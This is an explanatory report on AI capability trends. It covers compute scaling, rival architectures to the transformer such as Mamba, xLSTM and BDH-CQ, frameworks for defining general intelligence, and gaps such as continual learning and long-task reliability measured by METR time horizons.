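Larger pretraining runs explain little of the rise since 2024. GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times as much training compute as GPT-4 and scored 11 points higher on the index. But o1, which was trained to reason and was probably built on a much smaller model, had scored higher than GPT-4.5 two months earlier. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but scored 12 points higher. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, this was because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

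Pretraining has continued to improve. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI recently published how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time and proposed using this to pace AI development. Benchmark scores combine the gains from pretraining and reinforcement learning, so it would be easier to see how much progress comes from each if other companies published the same data.

Bogaart and colleagues report that the new AI computing capacity installed each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Much AI compute goes to experiments, reinforcement learning and answering users' questions, so a company can use far more compute without making its pretraining runs much larger.

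Reinforcement learning could grow especially fast because it started from a small base. If it takes up 1% of a training budget, a company can increase it tenfold and add only 9% to the total. A second tenfold increase roughly doubles the original total and brings reinforcement learning to half of the budget. A third would then multiply the whole budget by more than five. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* describes an analysis of this limit by Epoch AI. Part of the acceleration since 2024 could therefore be temporary, even though it shows no sign of ending in scores up to November 2026.

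## Why has no other architecture replaced the transformer?

Several other architectures can match transformers on many tasks at sizes up to about ten billion parameters. None has beaten them by enough to replace them in the largest models, and designs without attention are worse at recalling exact details from a text. Many developers have therefore combined these alternatives with attention. No known alternative seems likely to bring as large a gain as the transformer did, and testing a new design at full size is a big risk for a company.

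### The main rivals

| Design | How it differs | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | State-space layers instead of attention | 8 billion parameters, up to 3.5 trillion tokens | Level with a transformer on many tasks, behind on copying |
| RWKV-4 | Recurrent layers instead of attention | 14 billion parameters, 0.3 trillion tokens | Similar to transformers of the same size |
| xLSTM | An LSTM with a matrix as its state | 7 billion parameters, 2.3 trillion tokens | Similar to transformers of the same size |
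| LLaDA | Fills in hidden words in any order | 8 billion parameters, 2.3 trillion tokens | Close to Llama 3 of the same size |
| Ouro | Runs the same layers several times | 2.6 billion parameters, 7.7 trillion tokens | Similar to ordinary models of up to 12 billion |
| BDH-CQ | Recurrent memory and repeated computation | 150 million parameters, visual puzzles only | 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1 |

The Mamba-2 result is the most informative, because Nvidia trained the competing transformer on the same data. The developers of LLaDA and Ouro compared their models with ones that other companies had trained on different data, so differences in data could explain much of what they found.

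State-space models are the best-studied rivals. Albert Gu and Tri Dao released Mamba in December 2023. For each token t, a Mamba layer updates a state h and reads out a result y:

$$h_t=A_t\,h_{t-1}+B_t\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t^{\top}h_t$$

Here x is the input, A controls how much of the old state survives, B controls what the layer writes and C controls what it reads. In S4, an earlier state-space model, these three were the same for every token, so the layer couldn't decide what was worth remembering. Mamba computes them from the token itself. In the simplest case, where the state is a single number, the update becomes

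$$h_t=e^{-\Delta_t}h_{t-1}+(1-e^{-\Delta_t})\,x_t$$

and the model chooses Δ for each token. With Δ = 0.1, the state keeps 90% of its old value, which suits a filler word. With Δ = 3, it keeps 5% and takes nearly everything from the new token.

Substituting the first equation into itself again and again gives the output as a sum over all earlier tokens:

$$y_t=\sum_{s\le t}\big(C_t^{\top}A_tA_{t-1}\cdots A_{s+1}B_s\big)\,x_s$$

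This looks a lot like attention, with C as the query, B as the key and x as the value. But it has no softmax, and the product of the A's reduces the weight of older tokens. State-space layers are therefore closely related to the linear attention layers in today's hybrid models.

Nvidia's 2024 comparison also included a hybrid in which only about 7% of the layers were attention. The hybrid beat the pure transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. The pure Mamba models fell behind when they had to copy text exactly or learn a task from examples in the prompt.

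RWKV and xLSTM are recurrent networks redesigned so that processors can train them in parallel. The group behind xLSTM, led by LSTM co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, ran its own scaling study with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. xLSTM reached a lower loss than a transformer for the same training compute, and its advantage grew as the text got longer. If others confirm this, the old LSTM scaled poorly because of its particular design, not because recurrent networks in general do. Gundlach's team left out recurrent designs this recent, so their results can't settle the question.

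Text diffusion models and looped models are also rivals, but most of them still contain a transformer. A diffusion model like LLaDA starts from a fully masked answer, guesses all the missing tokens at once, keeps the most confident guesses and repeats. This replaces left-to-right generation, but the network that makes the guesses is a transformer without the usual mask over later tokens. Diffusion models can generate text quickly, though LLaDA's developers had found in an earlier study that they needed about 16 times as much training compute as left-to-right models to reach the same loss. A later version of LLaDA, with 100 billion parameters, was converted from an ordinary left-to-right model and inherited most of its training from that model.

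A looped model passes its data through the same block of layers several times. Running 24 layers four times gives the depth of a 96-layer model with a quarter of the parameters, which saves memory but not computation. Looping seems to help with problems that take many steps, which is also the idea behind BDH-CQ.

### BDH-CQ and ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids related by a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe a small model from the company Pathway that solves such puzzles without writing out any reasoning. It works in two stages:

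$$S_t=U(S_{t-1},D_t),\qquad H_{r+1}=F(H_r,S_K)$$

The model first reads the example pairs one by one, updating a memory after each. It then encodes the new grid as a workspace and repeatedly revises it using the finished memory before decoding an answer. No parameters change during this process. On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, with two attempts each, its score rose with more revision, from 21% at the lowest effort setting to 27% at the middle one and 29.5% at the highest.

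Many models score far higher, so Pathway's claim is about cost. Pathway puts its model's cost at $0.0007 per puzzle, compared with $0.04 for the cheapest setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 34.2%. OpenAI then cut Luna's price by 80%, which reduces Pathway's cost advantage from 57-fold to 11-fold. But Pathway counted only its own processor time, while the price a customer pays can include overheads and profit. Elsewhere, the paper gives a cost of $0.00265 per puzzle for the same 29.5% score, which would reduce the advantage to threefold.

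Pathway also trained BDH-CQ on ARC-style puzzles, whereas Luna is a general language model. To learn whether the architecture explains the result, someone would have to train a transformer of the same size on the same puzzles. Outsiders can't easily do this, because Pathway keeps the exact update rules and training recipe secret.

The score seems reliable. Two outside auditors, who are also co-authors of the paper, reproduced it without access to the model's parameters. Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer, said in a statement that he had also replicated it, according to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*. BDH-CQ also improves on earlier small puzzle-solvers such as HRM and TRM, which had to train on the example pairs from the test puzzles and cost over $1 per puzzle.

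BDH-CQ's limits are easier to see in tests where Engdahl's team made one rule gradually harder. After examples with two to four coloured bars, it could sort five bars almost without error, but with eight bars it got only 1 of 24 outputs right. On a similar set, adding an example with eight bars raised the number of correct outputs from 0 to 13 out of 24. The model failed in most cases that involved swapping two colours.

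Engdahl's team also state that the design follows transformer-like scaling laws from 1 billion to 600 billion parameters, but they give no losses to support this. Live Science describes 600 billion parameters as a size the company still plans to reach. For now, BDH-CQ is good evidence that a small recurrent model can learn new rules from a few examples, but it shows almost nothing about how well such a design would work as a large language model.

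### Why a fixed-size state loses exact recall

Linear layers, one of the designs whose state doesn't grow, have a precise limit on how much they can look up exactly. Suppose each key is two numbers, and a layer has stored the value 5 for the key (1, 0) and 2 for (0, 1). Because the layer reads its state with a linear operation, the key (1, 1) must return 5 + 2 = 7. If the text pairs that key with 3, the layer can store the 3 only by making at least one of the other answers wrong.

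With keys of 128 numbers, the same thing happens at the 129th pair. At most 128 keys can be independent of one another, so the answer for any further key already follows from the earlier ones. Attention doesn't have this limit because it stores each pair separately. More heads and layers let a linear model store more, and a nonlinear readout can fit more information into the same space, but a state of n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ texts, whatever the design.

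Nvidia's researchers saw the effect when they gave models a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one of the numbers. The pure Mamba models failed on lists well within the text length they had trained on, though they often got some of the digits right. The AI Field Guide's *Under the Hood* similarly describes Mamba in 2026 as competitive on many language tasks but sometimes weaker at precise recall over long distances.

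Adding a few attention layers fixes most of the recall problem, which is why hybrids have done better than pure rivals. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) compares the institute's strongest 7-billion-parameter transformer with its own hybrid, and reports that hybrids can match or beat transformers on standard benchmarks. The recall problem explains why models still use attention, but not why nobody has found something better than both transformers and hybrids.

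### Is the design near a ceiling?

One possible reason is that the transformer already predicts text nearly as well as any network could with the same compute and data. If so, rival architectures will at best roughly match it.

The history fits this fairly well. In 2021, researchers at Google tested many published changes to the transformer in a single codebase under the same conditions, and most brought no meaningful improvement. Most of the changes that did help were either small or had been developed in that same codebase, so the researchers suspected that many published gains depended on implementation details. Also in 2021, Liu, Dai and colleagues, in *Pay Attention to MLPs*, built a network without standard attention that matched transformers at predicting masked words but was worse at some tasks after further training. Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM later achieved roughly similar results with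 other designs.

*The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a proof that the computation attention requires must grow with the square of the text's length, unless a basic conjecture in complexity theory is false. The proof doesn't rule out a different operation that needs less computation and predicts text just as well.

Researchers keep finding small gains, so the transformer design can't be at its limit, although it could be close. RMSNorm, gated feed-forward networks and mixture of experts were among the few changes that passed Google's test, and all three became standard. Since then, the Qwen team has measured gains from learned residual streams and from replacing most attention layers with Gated DeltaNet.

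Training several well-tuned designs, each at many compute budgets, would settle whether architectures are near a ceiling. If they are, the designs' losses should converge as budgets grow. A single rival whose loss fell faster than the transformer's over a wide enough range would show that no ceiling is nearby. The xLSTM study comes closest to such a result, but researchers who didn't invent xLSTM need to replicate it.

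### Do chips and software favour it?

Graphics processors are built for large matrix multiplications, which make up most of a transformer's work. A rival architecture can need fewer operations and still be slower if it uses the processor less efficiently. If it needs 20% fewer operations but runs at 25% of the processor's theoretical speed, compared with 40% for the transformer, training takes 0.8 × 40/25 = 1.28 times as long.

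Sasha Rush, a researcher at Cornell Tech, told Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that the transformer's dominance can reinforce itself. The transformer works now, so chip designers build for it, which makes it more dominant and other designs harder to explore. Mamba's design changed under this pressure. Its first version relied on an operation that couldn't use the processor's matrix units. For Mamba-2, Dao and Gu turned most of the work into matrix multiplication, which made the central step two to eight times as fast, but they had to accept a simpler rule for how the state fades.

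It is hard to know whether a different design could have won with different chips. Merity (2019) used an ordinary desktop machine to train an LSTM-based model with a single attention head, and came close to the best results on a standard set of Wikipedia text. He wanted to show that the whole field could have gone another way. But he tested a small model on one benchmark, and later evidence suggests that the LSTM would have struggled even with different chips. In Gundlach's experiments, it needed more operations than the transformer to reach the same loss, even with no penalty for running slowly.

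That comparison also shows how to test the hardware explanation. If chips are holding a rival architecture back, it should beat the transformer when researchers count operations and lose when they count hours or dollars. A rival that loses on both measures has some other problem. The hardware barrier can't be very high for the newer linear layers, since several companies already run them in large hybrid models. Chips may matter more earlier, by discouraging people from working on designs that would run badly on them.

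### Could a better design look worse in small tests?

Architectures can also change places as they grow. Suppose a rival starts with 10% more excess loss than a transformer, but its loss falls with an exponent of 0.103 instead of 0.093. The two draw level when

$$\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{0.01}=1.1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{C}{C_0}=1.1^{100}\approx 14{,}000$$

where C₀ is the compute of the first test. A laboratory that tried the rival at 10¹⁸ operations would have to go beyond 10²² to see it win.

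A second team at Google looked for such reversals in 2022. It trained ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters and found that the best one changed with size, though mostly not in the newcomers' favour. The ordinary transformer wasn't the best at every size, but it improved most reliably with scale, so several rivals that looked good when small fell behind later. Shazeer has described the same experience at a large laboratory. According to 凤凰网科技's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026), a Chinese report on his career, he said on a podcast that improvements in small models may not survive at full scale, and that tricks that work separately may not work together.

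A hidden winner is therefore possible but not the usual case. In the example above, the rival gains about 2.3% on the transformer with every tenfold increase in compute, and careful researchers could detect this trend in a series of medium-sized runs long before the curves cross. They would miss it if they tested only one size, or if the advantage appeared suddenly at some threshold. A design that lost in small tests and then won in a large run would distinguish this explanation from the others, but none of the rivals discussed here has published such a result. Pathway's scaling claim would be relevant if the company released the curves.

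### Do laboratories have a reason to switch?

Even a design that looks promising in medium-sized tests may not get a full-size run. Suppose a company has enough compute for one large training run, and a new design has a 30% chance of doubling the value of that compute and a 70% chance of halving it, because the run fails partway and has to start again. The expected value is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95, slightly less than the 1 from the known design. It therefore makes sense for the company to keep the known design, even though the new one might be a major advance.

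People who have trained large models describe this kind of caution. Rush said companies have to plan their largest runs years ahead, so he expected them to avoid major changes. Jonathan Frankle, who helped build language models at MosaicML, told Latent Space in 2023 that his team had used ordinary full attention for very long texts because it was "known to work". He said methods from promising papers had disappointed the team many times when they implemented them themselves.

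If this explains the transformer's survival, companies should take more risks with architecture when extra compute is harder to get. There is some sign of that, since the boldest published changes come from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which operate under American restrictions on chip exports to China. But these companies also publish more than their American competitors, who may have changed just as much in private. Better evidence would come if scaling stopped producing worthwhile gains and laboratories searched hard for alternatives. Quickly finding something much better would show that caution had been the obstacle, while finding little would mean the transformer was probably near a ceiling.

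Caution is also only part of the explanation, because companies do adopt changes that they can test piece by piece. Hybrids, sparse attention and wider residual connections have all reached very large models within a few years of their invention. Caution most hinders designs that would replace the whole network at once.

On present evidence, caution and the lack of a clearly better rival explain more than the other two. They reinforce each other because a tenfold gain would justify the risk of a failed training run, but a 20% gain wouldn't. No published rival comes close to a tenfold gain over a modern transformer in general language modelling, although such a design may be possible.

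### The Rush–Frankle wager

Rush and Frankle have a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still have the best results on most benchmarked language-processing tasks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that it will, and Rush bet against it.

Rush made the bet partly because S4 was doing well on several tasks, and partly because of a talk he was preparing on how transformers had changed in five years. He had concluded that nothing important in their core structure was different. By October 2022 he expected to lose. He told Potts that the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing, and that he had taken his side because he was optimistic that a small lab could still come up with something radically new.

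Forecasters lean towards Frankle, but by very different margins. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) rose from 72% in October 2024 to 90% in February 2025 and 98% in November 2025, when it had 19 forecasters. *Is attention all you need?* on Manifold, a prediction site where people trade with play money, rose from 56% in August 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

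Some of that gap probably comes from doubts about the wording, since nobody has defined "Transformer-like". One trader reported that Rush, when asked about mixture of experts, said such a model still counts as long as the experts are transformers. Hybrids, which use recurrence in most of their layers, are harder to classify. When a trader asked about one of them, Jamba, the only answer was another trader's opinion that it would count.

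Other markets have tried to define what counts as a transformer more precisely, with different results. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* counts a new design as a replacement only if it differs from transformers as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks, so hybrids would probably still count as transformers. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a model as a transformer if attention layers, including linear attention, move most of the information between tokens. Under that rule Qwen3.5 is a transformer and Jamba, which has seven state-space layers for every attention layer, is not, even though linear attention and state-space layers compute nearly the same sum.

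Frankle should win on any ordinary reading of the terms, because every leading model with a published design still uses some attention. For closed models, the judges will have to guess. A win for Frankle would show that no complete replacement had taken over by 2027. It would be little evidence of whether the transformer had stopped improving, since a model could change drastically and still count as transformer-like.

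### What laboratories are working on now

In June 2026, Shazeer left Google, where he co-led the Gemini models, for OpenAI. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said Shazeer would lead the company's research on AI architecture, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*. Financial Express' *Altman says he waited 10 years to work with Noam Shazeer* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as calling Shazeer one of the people he had most wanted to work with since the company began. In his own announcement, as quoted in The Jewish Chronicle's *Who is the Orthodox Jewish AI genius*, Shazeer praised his colleagues at Google and said he looked forward to working with OpenAI's team, but didn't mention what he would work on.

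None of these statements commits OpenAI to replacing the transformer. 龙, in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”*, relays a report that the job covers both new architectures and further development of the existing one. But the appointment shows that OpenAI still considers architecture important enough to put one of the field's most expensive researchers in charge of it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the leading companies consider the problem solved.

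Published work elsewhere is similarly divided between improving the transformer and looking for alternatives. In October 2025, researchers at Meta and their collaborators released a systematic comparison of two kinds of hybrid, which place attention and Mamba either in alternate layers or side by side within a layer. Google DeepMind researchers have written about the transformer's difficulty tracking situations that change over the course of a text. Pathway is among the few companies pursuing a full replacement. Its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that transformers are badly suited to dealing with time and learning from experience, and that developers have glued written chains of thought on top.

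## Which components of general intelligence do current systems lack?

Current systems most clearly lack the ability to learn from experience and retain what they learn. They are also unreliable on long or open-ended work, and GPT-5, the newest model with published scores on a full list of human abilities, did badly at spatial tasks. In early 2026, systems seemed just as weak at learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment, but by September that weakness had almost disappeared on the main benchmark for this ability. How much is still missing depends partly on how researchers divide general intelligence into components.

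### Ten abilities from human testing

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, including the sceptic Gary Marcus, gives the most detailed division of general intelligence into components. Its structure comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of test results by looking for scores that rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test also tend to do well on others, the tests probably measure a shared ability. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom.

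According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks's team took a standard list of 16 broad abilities and dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, to keep those that a mind without a body could have. They arranged the rest into ten, each worth 10 points out of 100.

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
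| General knowledge | Explain a scientific or historical fact | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve algebra and calculus problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip under several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a list, or answer questions about a film just seen | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
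| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil without inventing facts elsewhere | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a shape to a rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech or repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text or react to a picture quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Mathematics and reasoning accounted for 13 of those points, and sight and hearing, which the tested GPT-4 didn't have, accounted for 10. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed contributed nothing to the gain. Both models scored 4 out of 6 for fluency in retrieving stored knowledge, but 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact.

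The table also shows a problem with using a human theory for machines. People acquire knowledge by remembering things, so it would be very strange for someone to have wide knowledge and no ability to form memories. GPT-5 scored 9 for knowledge despite scoring 0 for memory storage, because training had put the knowledge into its parameters. A list of abilities based on how people differ may therefore not be the best way to divide up what machines can do.

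### How a total can hide a missing ability

GPT-5's total is simply the sum of its ten scores:

$$9+10+10+7+4+0+4+4+6+3=57$$

Since every ability has the same weight, strength in one makes up for weakness in another. Hendrycks's team acknowledge that this can mislead, because a system could score 90 with no memory storage and still have a form of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, likewise doubts that a system that can't retain anything between sessions should count as generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere.

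*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises the use of an ordinary average. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores, each as a share of 10, and takes the tenth root. In this comparison, the first two systems and the last one are invented:

| System | Memory storage | Other nine, added up | Total | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good at everything | 9 | 81 | 90% | 90% |
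| Perfect except for storage | 0 | 90 | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 57 | 57% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with slight storage | 1 | 57 | 58% | 49% |

The first two systems have the same ordinary total but different geometric means. The geometric mean, however, is too sensitive near zero, where a single point of memory raises GPT-5's score from 0% to 49%. Neither number is a good summary, so Hendrycks's team recommend publishing all ten scores. A total of 57% also doesn't mean that more than half the time needed to reach general AI has passed, because the remaining points could be much easier or much harder to gain than the earlier ones.

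Another limitation is that the definition tests breadth rather than adaptability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the definition with fixing the list of abilities in advance, so that nobody can declare success on a favourable subset. But the paper notes that a system can pass without transferring its skills to new conditions.

### Google DeepMind's framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competing list, developed at Google DeepMind. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Two others, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Metacognition is knowledge of one's own thinking, such as recognising that an answer is a guess.

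This framework therefore treats learning as a separate faculty, but not mathematics, and it gives no overall score. Evaluators would give the same unpublished tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. A system above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real settings, but one below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle in some.

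Burnell's team haven't scored any real systems this way, and their published profiles are hypothetical. They consider existing tests inadequate, with large gaps in coverage of attention, metacognition, social cognition and learning. The lack of good tests for learning complicates the debate about general AI, because critics most often say that learning is the missing component.

The two frameworks also treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues want to test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because users never interact with the model alone. They admit this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Hendrycks's team call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they can create a brittle illusion of generality. A chatbot that saves notes about its users could therefore get much more credit for memory under Burnell's framework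 than under Hendrycks's.

### Five candidate gaps

Neither framework comes with published scores for the strongest models of late 2026, so newer evidence has to come from tests of individual abilities. Five of them come up repeatedly in arguments about what current systems lack:

| Ability | Meaning | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning new rules | Working out how an unfamiliar environment behaves | Games without instructions |
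| Sample efficiency | Becoming competent from little data | Count the attempts or examples needed, and compare with people |
| Continual learning | Lasting learning after training, without losing old abilities | Teach a procedure, then check days later that the system uses it and can still do everything else |
| Reliability over long tasks | Completing long work correctly almost every time | Find the longest tasks a system completes at a fixed success rate |
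| Physical and spatial understanding | Predicting how objects move and fit together, and keeping track of one's own position | Mental rotation, spotting impossible events in videos, handling new objects |

### Learning the rules of a new environment

Researchers can test this directly with ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games. Players receive no instructions, so they have to explore, build a model of how the game works, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that people can solve all the games.

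The best AI score at ARC-AGI-3's launch in March 2026 was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6, according to a revised version of the foundation's launch paper. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same kind of conditions and 99.9% under others, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

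The conditions differ in the harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and returns its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward notes it writes. But it discards the model's reasoning after each action, as The Decoder explained when an earlier OpenAI model did badly. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features to preserve that reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations.

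| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra did better with no extra reasoning than it did at maximum effort on the standard harness. This suggests that most of its failures on the standard harness came from losing track of what it had worked out, rather than from failing to work out the rules. People keep their thoughts between moves, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison with human players fairer. The standard harness also measures how well a model decides what to write down, an important skill for work that is too long to hold in memory. ARC Prize believes a future general AI should be able to manage under those conditions, and now publishes both scores.

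However, a harness can't create an ability the model lacks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of similar features on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had officially scored 7.8%. Tripling that score gives only about 23%, so much of Astra's advantage came from the model itself. Many news reports exaggerated that advantage by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two used different harnesses. In a like-for-like comparison with Sol's 7.8%, Astra's score is 62.7%.

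Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reports that an older model, Claude Opus 5, scored 99.95% with Strands' harness, compared with an official 30.16%. That is the vendor's own result, and a harness designed around these particular games could contribute some of the understanding the benchmark is supposed to measure.

Astra's notes suggest that it modeled the games. It invented a shorthand for positions, rules and planned moves, including details such as the turn number and which way its character was facing. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs to handle combat and moving guards.

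Still, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is true of few workplaces. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is a general AI. The result is better evidence that a weakness in 2026 can be overcome within six months than that Astra can handle any new environment.

### Sample efficiency

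The usual evidence for this gap is the contrast between human and machine learners. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, uses driving as an example. Its author needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida, whereas Waymo's self-driving system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's real-world total is over 130,000 times as large.

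The ratio of Waymo's mileage to a teenager's overstates the difference in how much driving each needs to learn. Waymo's system may have needed less than its total mileage, and a teenager starts with many years of experience seeing and moving. But language models show a similar contrast. Someone who read for two hours a day at 250 words a minute would read about 220 million words in 20 years, or roughly 300 million tokens. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly 5,000 times as many.

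Within a task, however, Astra with the Provider Adapter needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize drew its human baseline from about 500 members of the public, and the median included only people who completed the level, which makes it a fairly demanding standard. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after a machine could solve the games.

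Current models need enormous amounts of data to acquire their general abilities, but can then learn some new things from very little. Whether this counts as a gap in general intelligence depends on whether one counts the data used in that initial training. An employer who wants a system to learn an unfamiliar job only cares how much more data it needs, which may be little if the job is close enough to something in the training data. If it isn't, the company may have to produce thousands of examples before the system becomes useful.

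### Continual learning

A language model can learn a game's rules within one session without retaining them afterwards. Its parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can keep what it learns in a conversation only in the text it can still see or in stored notes. GPT-5's score of zero on Hendrycks's tests of long-term memory reflects this. The tests include recalling the address someone mentioned earlier in the day, summarising a draft from yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed that week.

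Long contexts and searchable notes greatly reduce the problem. If a model can read a million tokens, a team can give it all the documents for a small project each time it starts work, and many users won't notice that the model has learned nothing permanently. The Provider Adapter results show how much a system gains from not having to reconstruct its earlier reasoning.

But reading notes about past work is different from learning through experience. An accountant who has closed the books fifty times works faster and notices problems that would be hard to explain in written instructions. A system with notes can look up what happened last time, but it has to interpret them afresh, and they include only what it recorded. Hendrycks's team argue that long contexts take a lot of compute, can overload attention and don't scale to tasks with weeks of accumulated detail.

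Continual learning is the strongest candidate for a component that is missing rather than weak. How much it matters in practice is harder to judge, partly because, as Burnell's team describe, there are few good tests. A convincing test would measure whether a system gets better at a job over several months, compared with both a new employee and an identical system that can only consult its notes. If the two systems did equally well, that would suggest that notes are enough.

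### Reliability over long tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. It defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which it should succeed four times out of five. Both horizons refer to the human's working time, and the AI's is usually several times shorter.

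Both come from one fitted curve. If t is the human time for a task and h is the 50% horizon, the probability of success is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

where k describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* collects these values from METR's data:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes | 21–105 minutes |
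| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 minutes | 32–132 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes | 27–170 minutes |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon grew by about 40%. The intervals are too wide to conclude that reliability is falling behind, and METR reports very similar long-run trends for the two measures. But the absolute gap between them is large. The two values for Opus 4.6 imply k ≈ 0.59, and the same curve would put its 90% horizon at about 18 minutes and its 99% horizon at 19 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, nearly all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

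The accumulation of small errors, a common explanation for unreliability, does not fully explain Opus 4.6's results. If the model made fatal errors at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon, or almost four hours, but it is only 70 minutes, about 10%. The model therefore fails more short tasks and completes more long ones than a constant error rate would predict, so something other than length must make some tasks hard for it. METR found a similar pattern with GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where trying again would help.

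Horizons are also difficult to compare over time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Estimates of how fast horizons grow also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

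METR's original tasks can barely measure the strongest models anymore. In May 2026, METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they would take a person. METR's staff have since tried to extend the range they can measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of models on work relevant to AI research. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

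The same update found clear weaknesses in judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program can check the answers to METR's older tasks, so progress on them may not carry over to work that requires judgment.

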